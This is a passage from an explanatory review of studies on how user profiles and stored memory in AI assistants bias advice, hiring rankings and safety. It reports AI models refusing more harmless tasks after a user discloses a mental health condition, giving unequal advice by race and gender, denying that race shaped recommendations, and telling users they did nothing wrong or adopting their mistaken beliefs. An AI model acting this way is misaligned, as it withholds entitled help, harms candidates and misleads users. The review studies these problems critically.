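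For some models, having any profile at all mattered much more. Llama 3.2 90B lost 20 points even with the advantaged users. Some of that loss may have little to do with who the user is, because extra text can lower a model's accuracy whatever its content. When Fang and colleagues put unrelated conversations before the questions, Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy fell from 69.1% to 43.6%, whereas the user profiles had lowered it by less than two points.

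Distraction doesn't explain the gap between the two versions of each user, though. In further checks, the length, tone and reading difficulty of the profiles didn't account for it either. The gap also remained when the system retrieved only the three most relevant sentences of a profile, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet scoring 78.3% with the advantaged users and 74.4% with the disadvantaged ones.

It is less clear which part of being disadvantaged makes the difference. When the researchers varied only income, education or disability, they found no significant effect in any of three models. But they used just ten profiles for each, so they could easily have missed a small effect. The original pairs could also differ in race and gender. For example, the advantaged historian is a white man and the disadvantaged one is a Black woman.

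A second test used requests for advice written in the user's own voice, such as what to do about feeling anxious before a presentation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose worse advice for women and non-binary users than for men, while Qwen3 4B, when allowed to reason first, chose better advice for them. An auditor therefore can't assume that a bias found in one model will appear in another, or that it will favour the same groups if it does. The models in both tests date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures may not hold for current assistants.

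### Uneven safety

In the experiment by Vijjini and colleagues, stating any identity made GPT-3.5 safer, meaning it responded to fewer of the requests it should refuse, but the size of the improvement depended on the identity. Across several models, saying the user was a minor tended to increase safety, and saying the user was non-binary tended to reduce it. Extra caution with a child is reasonable, because the right response to a request for a dirty joke depends on age, but there is no obvious similar reason to be less careful with a non-binary adult.

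Extra caution also has a cost when it spreads to harmless requests. Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as web search. Some runs included no information about the user. Others began with a short biography of a project coordinator who likes reading, films and travel. A third set added one sentence to the biography: "I have a mental health condition." These are the average scores, in per cent, for completing harmless tasks:

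| Model | No biography | Biography | Biography and disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 59.5 | 50.7 | 44.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64.2 | 54.6 | 51.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 62.3 | 55.7 | 51.9 |

Refusals of harmless tasks rose too. In all three models, the bland biography caused more than half of the total drop. The disclosure added a modest effect, which was not always statistically reliable after Yildirim corrected for the number of comparisons. GPT-5 mini's score stayed near 75% throughout.

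The harmless tasks were counterparts of malicious ones, so they probably looked more suspicious than everyday ones, and refusals may well be rarer in ordinary use. The biography and the disclosure also tended to make the agents complete less of the malicious tasks, so the added caution had some benefit. But *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) found that stored memories can also weaken the safeguards of personalised assistants.

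### Different advice on identical facts

Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, tested whether a person's earlier conversation changes the advice they get. They took 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots and added the same new question to the end of each. Some questions described a job offer and the user's qualifications and asked what starting salary to request. Others asked whether the user should see a doctor about a symptom, had a certain legal right or was eligible for a government benefit. A doctor confirmed that the right answers to the medical questions did not depend on the user's demographic group.

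The researchers tested two open models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B, and found differences in every area:

- **Salary:** both models suggested lower salaries to users who were not white. Llama 3 suggested higher salaries to women than to men.
- **Medicine:** both models were more likely to tell most non-white groups to seek care than white users with the same symptoms. Qwen3 was less likely to tell non-binary users to do so than men.
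- **Law:** Llama 3 gave women and non-binary users answers that favoured their side of a dispute more often than it did for men.
- **Benefits:** both models were less likely to tell women and non-binary users that they were eligible, although gender had no bearing on eligibility.

In some areas, the answers showed statistically significant differences between Black and white users, or between women and men, on more than half of the questions. With thousands of conversations behind each comparison, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. The largest average salary gap was just over $400 a year, less than 1% of a $60,000 salary. Kearney and colleagues also chose the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain, where a slight influence is most likely to change the answer, so the proportion of everyday questions affected is probably much lower.

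According to the paper's title, the differences come from how people talk, but the experiment did not separate wording from subject matter. Some users may also have stated their identity outright. In the later study of real conversations described in the previous section, the topic predicted the advice much better than the user's demographic group did. Whatever the cause, a salary suggestion that is too low could lead Dana, the bookkeeper, to ask for too little.

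### Recommendations that follow a stereotype

Advice about where to live or study is harder to judge, because a user's background can be a good reason to change it. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) sent about 120,000 artificial requests to seven chatbots, asking them to recommend universities, or neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago. Some requests stated the user's race, while others hinted at it through dialect or by mentioning something associated with a racial group, such as volunteering with an organisation that mainly serves Black communities.

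For each request, the researchers calculated the average share of the user's racial group in the recommended places. Stating the user's race had a large effect on this share for every group except white users. Mentioning something associated with the user's group had a smaller but consistent effect, and dialect alone had very little effect.

The chatbots were poor at explaining this. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet denied that race had influenced its answer, the neighbourhoods it had recommended to Black users were 17.1% Black on average, compared with 12.5% when it had no cue to the user's race. So a user who suspects a stereotyped answer can't check by asking the chatbot.

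Kantharuban and colleagues accept that some of this personalisation is welcome. A student who writes "keep in mind, I am Black" may well want to hear about historically Black universities, but one who only mentions volunteering has not asked for that and may not be Black. Ignoring race altogether would not be neutral, because the recommendations with no racial cue were already close to those for white users.

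Even when a user wants race taken into account, the model can do it badly. Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro both adapted their neighbourhood recommendations to the user's race. But the neighbourhoods Llama recommended to users who said they were Black contained only 7.8% of the three cities' Black residents, while those Gemini recommended contained more than half.

### How PRISK measures irrelevant details and missing options

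Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, developed a test, PRISK, that shows which part of a user's data causes a change. They ran 13 models under four conditions:

- **No data:** the model sees only the question.
- **Profile:** the model also sees ten attributes of the user, including age, gender, profession, finances, health, emotional state and a stated preference.
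- **Retrieved memory:** a routing step decides whether the question calls for memories. If it does, the system supplies the three closest matches from the user's past conversations.
- **Both:** the model sees the profile and any retrieved memories.

Some profiles came from real Reddit posts and others were synthetic. All the memories were synthetic, and the researchers designed them to relate to the question without helping to answer it. For example, a user who works in the culinary arts and once enjoyed the food in Paris asks about the causes of the French Revolution.

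The first measure is irrelevant personalisation, which means using personal details that the question doesn't need. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained the difference between two measures of national income to a retired police officer, but then compared them to crime statistics. It also ended an explanation of balance sheets for a tired new parent by suggesting that they contact their college's counselling service. A model judge, GPT-5.1, scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted the scores to a scale on which 100 means no irrelevant details.

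Similar lapses occur with profiles drawn from real behaviour. *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026) describes a model that was asked about hazardous incidents and framed its answer around the user's interest in *Barbie* and *Tamako Market*, an anime series.

The second measure is preference narrowing, the omission of options that would be useful to the user because the profile steers the model away from them. The researchers took 100 open questions, such as how to earn extra income, and collected the answers that models gave to 50 fictional users. They merged these into one list of about 20 options per question. A model then marked which options would be useful to each user. Useful-item recall is the share of those options that the model being tested mentions:

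$$\text{UIR} = \frac{|C \cap A|}{|A|}$$

$A$ is the set of options useful to this user and $C$ is the set the model recommends. Suppose Dana asks how to earn extra income, and ten of the 20 options on the list would suit her. Without her profile, the model recommends eight of those ten, so its recall is 80%. With her profile, it recommends five options, only four of them among the ten, so its recall falls to 40%.

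The attribute exclusion rate shows whether a model withholds a useful option from one group more than from others. For a given option, it is the difference between two rates:

$$\text{AER} = \text{exclusion rate in the group} - \text{exclusion rate among everyone else}$$

Suppose consulting would suit all 50 users, ten of whom are in poor health. If the model leaves it out for seven of those ten and for eight of the other 40, the exclusion rate is 70% for users in poor health and 20% for the rest, a difference of 50 percentage points.

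Wang and colleagues interpret a large difference as evidence that the attribute caused the omission, but users in poor health may also be older or poorer, and either could be the real cause. The measure also divides the number of useful options omitted by everyone in the group, including people the option doesn't suit. Suppose consulting suits all ten users in poor health but only 20 of the other 40, and the model omits it for half of the people it suits in each group. The rates are then 50% and 25%, a difference of 25 points, even though the model was equally likely to mention consulting to a suitable person in either group.

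### What PRISK found

Higher scores are better in both halves of this table. Without any user data, every model scored at least 99.4 for avoiding irrelevant details, so the table omits that column.

| Model | Avoiding irrelevant details: profile | Memory | Both | Useful-item recall: no data | Profile | Memory | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86.3 | 100 | 86.0 | 87.4 | 34.2 | 66.4 | 35.1 |
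| GPT-5.4 mini | 97.3 | 100 | 96.5 | 86.5 | 46.9 | 85.1 | 39.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.5 | 99.3 | 33.8 | 86.2 | 40.1 | 46.4 | 34.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0 | 99.6 | 15.6 | 83.0 | 35.1 | 41.5 | 30.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.7 | 98.6 | 21.5 | 71.3 | 37.0 | 54.4 | 22.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 60.0 | 91.4 | 61.5 | 77.8 | 50.4 | 53.0 | 48.9 |
| Average of all 13 | 50.9 | 95.4 | 54.0 | 81.3 | 43.5 | 55.0 | 39.6 |

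A user's profile can narrow a model's answers even when the model doesn't mention the details in it. GPT-5.4 rarely mentioned irrelevant details, but its recall of useful items fell by more than half when it was given a profile. A user would probably notice an odd remark about their old job but would have no way to tell that a suggestion was missing.

Profiles also made some answers wrong. On rewritten questions from standard tests of arithmetic, common sense and general knowledge, accuracy fell by up to 4.3% when the model had a profile. (PRISK also measures how far a profile slants answers towards the user's opinions, which a later section covers.)

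To separate the effects of the profile and the memories, the researchers fitted a regression to the scores for 200 pairs of a user and a question, each under all four conditions:

$$\text{score} = b_0 + b_1 P + b_2 M + b_3 PM + r + e$$

$P$ is 1 in the conditions with a profile and 0 in the others, and $M$ is the same for retrieved memory. The term $r$ allows for some pairs being harder than others, and $e$ is random error. On the original 1 to 5 scale for irrelevant details, a profile lowered the score by 2.05 points and memory by a negligible 0.01. The interaction, $b_3$, was +0.36, so the two together lowered the score by 1.70, slightly less than the profile alone. For useful-item recall, the profile's coefficient was −0.055 and memory's was −0.025.

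The profile did more damage on both measures, but partly because the model was always given the profile, whereas the routing step could classify a question as needing no memories. An assistant that puts a summary of its memories before every request might behave more like the profile condition.

The size of the narrowing is also uncertain. If the regression uses the same scale as the formula for recall, it implies that a profile lowers recall by 5.5 points, but average recall in the main results fell by 38 points. A separate check on the number of retrieved memories also gives different scores from the main results. With a profile and three memories, Claude Haiku 4.5's recall was 62.5% in the check and 30.6% in the main results. For avoiding irrelevant details, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 20.0 in the check and 79.1 in the main results. The check and the main results may have used different questions.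 PRISK is therefore better evidence that profiles narrow answers than of how much they narrow them or which model is worst.

### Do users want narrower answers?

People often use an assistant to avoid reading through 20 options. If Dana has said that she hates driving, a list without delivery work is better for her. Useful-item recall partly accounts for this, since it counts only options that the judge considered useful to that user. Human reviewers agreed with those judgements about 84% of the time. But the metric counts all useful options equally, so a model that picked Dana's best four out of ten would get the same 40% as one that picked her worst four.

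Wang and colleagues also asked people to rate the answers' usefulness from 1 to 5. On the questions about narrowing, the average rating fell only slightly, from 4.6 without user data to 4.5 with a profile and 4.3 with a profile and memories, even though average recall fell by about half. On the questions about irrelevant details, raters slightly preferred the personalised answers, which averaged 3.4 with a profile, compared with 3.1 without. The researchers conclude that whether such changes are desirable depends on what the assistant is for. A reference to the user's mood might be welcome in a companion app but distracting in an encyclopaedia entry.

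These ratings weaken the claim that narrowing is always harmful. However, the raters were judging answers written for fictional users, and they had nothing to lose if a good suggestion was missing. Someone who reads four sensible ideas for extra income also has little reason to suspect that six others were left out.

Evidence from people asking on their own behalf is mixed. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with an assistant every day for five days. Some used a personalised assistant and others used one that knew nothing about them. How useful people found the assistant changed more with repeated use than with personalisation, so tailoring may add less than its popularity with developers suggests. People with personalised assistants did differ somewhat in how they sought advice and shared information.

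The case for narrowing is weakest when the missing options follow a stereotype. On PRISK's question about extra income, models steered users aged 22 or under towards online surveys and other small digital tasks, and women towards selling crafts and freelance photography. They were less likely to suggest consulting to users in poor health, even though it may suit someone who can't do physical work. This analysis covered one question with 42 possible answers, so about two differences per attribute could appear significant by chance. But a preference for short lists would not explain a pattern like this, because a list that includes consulting can be just as short.

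## What happens when stored history carries prejudice against other people?

When a user asks an assistant to judge other people, bias in the user's history can harm someone who has never used the assistant. The most direct evidence comes from hiring, where recruiters already have assistants that learn from them. LinkedIn intends its Hiring Assistant, which flags qualified candidates, to adapt to each recruiter's feedback and preferences, according to Fortune (2025). LeadDev reports that it also learns from on-screen behaviour, such as opening the same candidate's profile several times. So a recruiter who never mentions gender can still leave a history that favours men.

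### A recruiter's history in a hiring agent

In *From Personalization to Prejudice*, Gharat, Agrawal and Patro (2026) tested histories like this in a simulated recruitment agent. Their data came from Bias in Bios, a collection of short professional biographies labelled by gender and profession. They created 10,000 job postings and assigned them at random to 1,000 simulated recruiters. For each posting, they drew four to ten candidates from the right profession and had the recruiter shortlist one. The choice depended on how closely each biography matched the profession and on the profession's gender balance, so the recruiter was more likely to pick a man in a field where most of the biographies belonged to men.

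None of these recruiters expressed an opinion about men or women. Their histories contained only choices, which the agent could use at three stages:

1. **Query writing:** GPT-4.1 nano expands the recruiter's request using the memory, and GPT-4.1 turns the result into a full job description.
2. **Retrieval:** the system compares the description with a separate pool of biographies and returns the 20 closest matches.
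3. **Re-ranking:** GPT-4.1 reorders the 20 candidates using the job description and a summary of the recruiter's memory.

Re-ranking doesn't change how many men and women are on the list, so the researchers measured who gets the best places. They gave each rank $r$ a gain that shrinks further down the list, and divided it by the total for all $n$ places:

$$\text{Gain}(r)=\frac{1}{\log_2(r+1)}, \qquad \text{Attention}(r)=\frac{\text{Gain}(r)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\text{Gain}(j)}$$

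Men's share of attention is the sum of the gains for the places men hold, divided by the sum for the whole list. In a list of four, the gains are 1, 0.63, 0.50 and 0.43. If two men hold the top two places and two women hold the bottom two, the men receive 1.63 out of 2.56, or about 64% of the attention. In a list of 20, the first place gets 14% and the last gets 3%. The formula is a common assumption about how people read ranked lists, and nobody checked it here against real recruiters.

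In Experiment 0, the agent searched using only the recruiter's original request. Experiment 1 took the same results and re-ranked them using the memory. For Experiment 2, the researchers made the search return ten men and ten women before the re-ranking. In Experiment 3, the agent wrote a personalised query from a memory without the gender attribute, and Experiment 4 added re-ranking. Experiment 5 personalised every stage and included gender. The table shows men's share of attention, in per cent, for recruiters whose memories recorded the selection of men and for those whose memories recorded the selection of women:

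| Experiment | Men selected before: retrieved | Re-ranked | Women selected before: retrieved | Re-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1: original request | 83 | 84 | 61 | 51 |
| 2: ten men and ten women | 53 | 58 | 52 | 40 |
| 3 and 4: personalised query without gender | 61 | 68 | 37 | 30 |
| 5: personalised query with gender | 61 | 69 | 26 | 21 |

The two groups of recruiters already differed by 22 points in Experiment 0, before the agent had used any memory, so personalisation can't explain that gap. It probably arose because recruiters who had picked men were more often hiring for professions with many men in the candidate pool. Comparing the same list before and after re-ranking is therefore safer than comparing the two groups.

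The clearest result comes from Experiment 2, where re-ranking raised men's share from 53% to 58% for recruiters who had picked men and lowered it from 52% to 40% for those who had picked women. These shifts are larger than they look because, with ten men and ten women, men's share can only range from about 35%, when every woman ranks above every man, to about 65%, when every man ranks above every woman. The fall from 52% to 40% is almost three quarters of the largest fall possible.

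Re-ranking pulls a list towards the recruiter's earlier choices, which can increase or reduce its gender imbalance. This is more exact than Gharat and colleagues' conclusion that re-ranking amplifies bias. In their Experiment 5, when retrieval gave a roughly balanced list, re-ranking raised men's share from 53% to 64% for recruiters who had picked men. But when retrieval gave mostly men to recruiters who had picked women, re-ranking lowered men's share from 82% to 69%.

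The evidence that query writing adds bias is weaker. In Experiment 3, the gap between the two groups of recruiters was 24 points, hardly wider than the 22 points without memory. It grew to 35 points only in Experiment 5, where the agent had the gender attribute.

A query that never mentions gender could still favour men through its wording. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) compared job postings that stress traits such as ambition and dominance with postings that stress cooperation. Six open models, acting as recruiters, scored women 0.82 points lower on a 10-point scale for the first kind of posting than for the second, while men's scores did not change. An agent that bases a job description on a history of hiring men might use such wording, though neither study tested this.

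The agent mentioned a gender preference, unprompted, in 60.5% of the personalised queries it wrote. The researchers also used GPT-4.1 to classify the summaries of the recruiters' memories, and it labelled 73% of them as favouring or disfavouring candidates of one gender. The recruiters had never stated such a preference, and shortlisting a man in a mostly male profession is poor evidence of one. The agent inferred too much about the recruiters, and this harms the candidates.

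Differences in merit, as Gharat and colleagues measured it, don't explain the agent's new order. They rated every candidate by how closely their biography, without its gender terms, matched the profession. For candidates of the gender that the memory did not favour, they then counted how many less relevant candidates of the other gender ranked above them. In Experiment 5, re-ranking increased the total in 77% of cases. Similarity between a biography and a profession is, however, a crude measure of merit.

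A recruiter might still prefer the personalised list, because its top five candidates were more like the recruiter's earlier picks (average similarity 0.52, against 0.41 without personalisation). But a list that matched those picks only in gender would probably also score higher, so we can't tell from this measure whether the candidates suited the job better.

All these results come from artificial histories and from GPT-4.1, a model released in early 2025. *Memories That Discriminate*, another study of a hiring agent, also found that the agent introduced bias and passed it on through several steps of its work, so the result is less likely to be specific to one design.

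### Prejudiced remarks in a long history

Some histories contain opinions as well as choices. The landlord in the first section complained in several chats that tenants of a certain nationality never pay. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated 100-turn conversations in *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory* to see what happens as remarks like his build up.

In each turn, the simulated user asked a question from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. GPT-5 nano rewrote some of the questions to include a prejudiced remark, without changing the problem. The user might blame a failed project on a Black colleague, show patronising concern for a group, or present a stereotype as a statistical fact. The system stored every question with the model's answer. The chance of a rewrite was 0, 10, 20 or 30%, so at the highest rate the memory held about 30 prejudiced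 remarks by the end.

Every 20 turns, the researchers froze the memory and gave the model a separate test, during which it could retrieve old memories but not save new ones. The test has 3,776 scenarios, and the model responds to each with a score from 0 to 100, such as where a worker's salary should fall or how far to trust a borrower. Versions of a scenario differ only in the person's group. The scenarios cover nine domains: race, gender, income, age, nationality, religion, sexual orientation, disability and appearance.

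For each domain, Ma and colleagues calculated how far apart the groups' average scores were:

$$\text{group dispersion} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(s_k-\bar{s})^2}$$

$K$ is the number of groups, $s_k$ is the average score for group $k$, and $\bar{s}$ is the mean of those averages. Suppose three groups have average scores of 70, 64 and 61. Their mean is 65, so the differences from it are 5, −1 and −4. The squares of these differences add up to 42, and a third of that is 14. The dispersion is the square root of 14, or about 3.7. If all the groups had the same average, the dispersion would be 0.

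Group dispersion doesn't show which group is disadvantaged, and it can even fall when prejudiced remarks lower a group's score. Before any remarks, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave people with a physical disability an average score of 95, compared with 86 for people with no disability and 87 for neurodivergent people. If prejudiced remarks lowered the average for people with a physical disability to 86, the dispersion would fall from 4.3 to 0.4.

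Chance can also raise the dispersion. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) warn in *AgentFairBench* that random variation spreads group averages even when a model treats everyone alike. With six groups, the expected distance between the highest and lowest averages is about 2.25 times the expected difference between two runs. Ma and colleagues avoid much of this problem by measuring the change since turn 0, but a long memory could also make a model's answers more erratic, which would raise the dispersion without any prejudice.

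### How far the prejudice accumulated and spread

Ma and colleagues tested six models, each with three memory systems. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash changed little, even when the user made many prejudiced remarks. Dispersion rose more in the two large open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-Next-80B. The small open model, Llama 3.2 3B, was much more resistant.

The researchers suggest that commercial developers train their models more strictly for safety and that small models are worse at picking up cues from their input, but they tested neither explanation. The first is based on comparing three commercial models with three open ones, which also differ in size, age and developer, and the second is based largely on one small model.

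The choice of memory system mattered too. These are the increases in average dispersion by turn 80, when the chance of a prejudiced remark was 30%:

| Memory system | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude Haiku 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | +5.65 | +0.72 |
| LangMem | +2.31 | +2.43 |
| Letta | +1.72 | +0.23 |

With LangMem, the commercial model became slightly more biased than the open one. DeepSeek's bias increased more than three times as much with Mem0 as with Letta. An auditor who tests a model with one memory system can't assume the result applies to another.

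The models also treated groups differently before the first remark. Applying the formula to DeepSeek's scores at turn 0 gives an average dispersion of about 7.2 across the nine domains. Dispersion rose by 5.65 with Mem0, which is large by comparison, but most of the dispersion at turn 80 was already present at turn 0. For example, with no history to draw on, DeepSeek's average score was 90 for people with high incomes and 49 for people with low incomes.

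In a further experiment, the simulated user expressed only one kind of prejudice, and the researchers also tested the other eight domains. Dispersion rose in 70.19% of the pairings between the expressed prejudice and another domain. For example, remarks that poor people are unreliable often coincided with larger penalties for racial minorities in hiring tasks. However, the percentage counts increases of any size, and random variation alone would produce an increase in about half of the pairs. The result suggests that prejudice spreads between domains, but less strongly than 70% might imply.

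Age was an exception, in that remarks about older workers often reduced the dispersion in other domains, even though the model discriminated severely against older people. Ma and colleagues suggest, again without testing it, that these remarks, which describe older people as slow to learn, led the model to weigh efficiency more heavily and traits such as religion less. Alternatively, the remarks may have lowered the scores of groups that had started with high ones, which would reduce dispersion without making the model fairer.

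In the experiment, three of every ten requests contained a stereotype, and the remarks often contrasted two groups directly. Few real users would express stereotypes that often, so the results show what can happen under heavy exposure, but not how much a landlord's four or five complaints over a year would matter. None of the six models is current, and Claude Haiku 3 dates from early 2024.

Evidence from newer models is mixed. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents memories about a user's private life and then a professional task. An agent that remembered a user's habit of skimming novels chose a quick check instead of a thorough one before merging a large product catalogue. Across eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, such memories shifted 38% to 83% of the critical settings towards worse values, compared with 5% to 12%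 for neutral memories.

Those rates are a worst case, because the researchers repeatedly revised the scenarios to produce the largest shift. When they used memories written for a different task, the increase over the rate with neutral memories fell from 43 to 18 percentage points for GPT-5.4, but only from 74 to 63 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The memories also described preferences such as thrift and impatience, not views about groups of people.

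The memory systems often removed the personal context from a preference and stored it as a general rule, which seems especially relevant to the landlord. "I had trouble with two tenants from that country" might similarly become "avoids tenants from that country".

By contrast, *Memory Contagion* (Liu, 2026) found that an older DeepSeek model picked up a bias towards long answers from stored examples, but a newer DeepSeek model and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not. This was a small study of a harmless habit, and the test of Claude was a single exploratory run. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every model picks up the biases in its memory.

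### When decisions become memories

In both of the main studies, the influence ran in one direction. Gharat and colleagues fixed the recruiters' histories before the agent ranked anybody, and Ma and colleagues kept the test decisions out of the memory. A working assistant might save its own shortlists, along with the recruiter's reactions to them, and use both the next time. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes this cycle with two equations, which in a slightly simplified form are:

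$$a_t = \pi(x_t, R(M_t, x_t)), \qquad M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t)$$

At step $t$, the model $\pi$ takes the request $x_t$ and whatever $R$ retrieves from the memory $M_t$, and produces an action $a_t$, such as a shortlist. The system then uses $U$ to update the memory with the request, the action and the outcome $o_t$. Because the updated memory helps determine the next action, a biased shortlist could become evidence for another biased shortlist.

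None of these studies measured an assistant's stored decisions increasing its prejudice against a real social group. The design of these systems makes such a feedback loop possible, but whether the prejudice would grow depends on how strongly each round of decisions affects the next.

Suppose a recruiter always chooses from equal numbers of men and women, and 60% of the people they picked in the last round were men, 10 points above an even split. If each round multiplies this excess by 1.2, men's share rises to 62%, then 64.4%, then 67.3%. If each round halves the excess instead, the share falls to 55%, then 52.5%, and the bias gradually disappears.

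The results of Experiment 2 could fit either case. Men received 58% of the attention when the memories recorded men being selected. If recruiters then picked candidates in proportion to attention, only 58% of the new picks would be men, and the new histories would probably lean less towards men than the old ones. But a recruiter who always takes the top candidate could pick a man nearly every time, even if the model's bias towards men is slight.

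People may well follow an assistant's ranking closely. *BiasLab* (2026) cites an experiment in which people saw recommendations from a racially biased AI and chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time. Without the AI, they chose candidates from different groups at equal rates. A working product could then store such choices in the recruiter's history as if they were the recruiter's own preferences.

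The history would also lack evidence about people the recruiter never considered. If the assistant ranks a woman 19th and the recruiter never opens her profile, the memory can't record that the recruiter would have liked her. The film list in the first section has the same problem because it never offers science fiction. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a review, warns that training a system on such one-sided feedback makes its data less representative.

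The closest measurements of a complete loop concern unsafe advice. In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models a memory that mixed correct and misleading notes on topics such as health and money. After each of three rounds of questions, they saved the model's answer to the memory. In one version, a simulated user also praised risky shortcuts and criticised careful answers. With that feedback, Llama 3.3 70B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 83% in the first round to 90% in the third. Without it, the rate barely changed, from 82% to 81%. DeepSeek-V3.2's rate rose from 85% to 89% with the feedback and fell from 84% to 81% without it.

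In these question-and-answer tasks, the user's reactions seem to have done more harm than the stored answers. But in tasks where the models used tools, the unsafe rate rose in both models even without feedback, for example from 76% to 84% in DeepSeek-V3.2. Some of that increase may reflect harder questions, since the questions changed from round to round.

Bias doesn't always grow steadily with repeated exposure. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, asked 12 models for yes-or-no judgements on computer code, online comments and meals after a run of earlier verdicts in the same conversation. When most of the earlier verdicts were "no", for example, the models became more likely to say "no" again. The average shift was about five percentage points and was the same after 5 verdicts as after 50. It was about twice as large on items where the model had been uncertain. If stored decisions work similarly, a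 few biased ones could cause most of the harm early on, mainly to borderline candidates. But Temkit tested verdicts within a single conversation, not a memory that the system rewrites and searches.

A loop might even create a prejudice the user never had. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had models assign tasks to members of invented groups that did not differ. The models developed biases about the groups and assigned tasks less fairly than human participants did. Newer and larger models did worse. The researchers connect this to the trade-off between exploring and exploiting. A model that gets a good result from one group may keep choosing that group and never learn that the others are just as good. A hiring agent could do the same after one successful hire, though a task with invented groups leaves out most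 of what a recruiter would know about a candidate.

The design of some memory systems could strengthen such a loop. *MEMOIR* (2026) presents a system that raises the importance of memories that appear in successful runs. It warns that this could make biased memories more likely to be retrieved, but does not measure the effect. In hiring, "success" might mean only that the recruiter accepted the shortlist.

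Deleting a biased note may not remove its influence. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) studied agents that draw general rules from records of their past tasks. A faulty rule affects what the agent does, and the agent may later draw the same rule from the record of those actions, even after the original is deleted. The paper found associations between earlier and later rules that fit this account, but did not show that it always happens, and its tasks did not involve prejudice. If hiring agents behave similarly, a recruiter who deletes the note "prefers male candidates" would still have the shortlists that the note helped to produce, and the agent could infer the same preference from them.

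## How do a user's own opinions come back as slanted answers?

The landlord's stored complaints about tenants can harm an applicant he asks about, but they can also change what the assistant tells him. If he asks whether he was wrong to turn a family down, a model that has stored his opinions may tell him what he already thinks.

Researchers call this sycophancy, which means agreeing with or mirroring the user at the expense of accuracy or balance. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park et al., 2025) distinguishes two forms. In agreement sycophancy, the model too readily tells users they are right. In perspective sycophancy, it presents a subject from the user's point of view, perhaps without saying it agrees.

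### Telling users they did nothing wrong

Earlier tests of sycophancy mostly used short exchanges with no history. Jain and colleagues asked 38 students at American colleges to spend two weeks using a chatbot running GPT-4.1 mini for anything they would normally ask an assistant. Each student made 90 requests on average, all in one long conversation.

The researchers then took ten posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's users had decided that all ten posters had. Five models answered shortened versions of these posts, with and without a student's data. A model judge counted an answer as sycophantic only if it did not hint that the user had done something wrong. The judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

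The table shows how often each model cleared the user when it had no context, and the estimated change in percentage points when it had a student's conversation or a memory profile drawn from that conversation:

| Model | No context (%) | Student's conversation | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36 | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 73 | +4 | +16 |
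| Llama 4 Scout | 61 | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41 | no significant change | no significant change |

Gemini 2.5 Pro cleared the user about 75% of the time when given a memory profile. The prompt that supplied the profile also told the model to personalise its answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the details about the student.

Some of the increase had nothing to do with the user. Agreement rose by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 points in Gemini 2.5 Pro when the researchers put unrelated, computer-generated conversations before the question. Llama's results are less reliable because the researchers had to exclude 38% of the students' conversations, to which it had responded with gibberish. The results for GPT-5.1, the newest of the five models, show that user data doesn't always make a model more agreeable, though even without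 that data it judged the user not at fault in 41% of cases.

### How a memory system loses a correction

Suppose Dana, the bookkeeper, told her assistant in April that a little freelance income wouldn't affect her benefit claim. The assistant replied that she had to report it. She repeated her view, then changed the subject. A memory system might store only "User believes that small freelance earnings don't affect benefits".

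*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) tested how notes like this affect later answers. For each of 598 questions on science, medicine and everyday morals, a model invented a mistaken belief that would lead to a particular wrong answer. Two models then acted out a short conversation in which the user held on to the belief and the assistant politely corrected it. Finally, five models answered the original question after seeing either the full conversation or only the memories that one of three commercial systems (Mem0, MemOS and Zep) had extracted from it.

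The main measure covers only questions that the model gets right when it has no context:

$$\text{sycophancy rate} = \frac{\text{answers that switch from right to the user's wrong option}}{\text{questions answered correctly without context}}$$

These are the rates, in per cent, for three of the five models:

| Questions | Model | Full conversation | Mem0 | MemOS | Zep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and medicine | GPT-5.2 | 1.5 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 3.8 |
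| Science and medicine | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.0 | 6.8 | 3.7 | 6.0 |
| Science and medicine | Kimi K2.5 | 2.7 | 7.7 | 6.5 | 8.8 |
| Morals | GPT-5.2 | 6.1 | 41.0 | 34.6 | 17.1 |
| Morals | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.6 | 40.2 | 22.3 | 15.9 |
| Morals | Kimi K2.5 | 16.2 | 69.8 | 61.1 | 31.8 |
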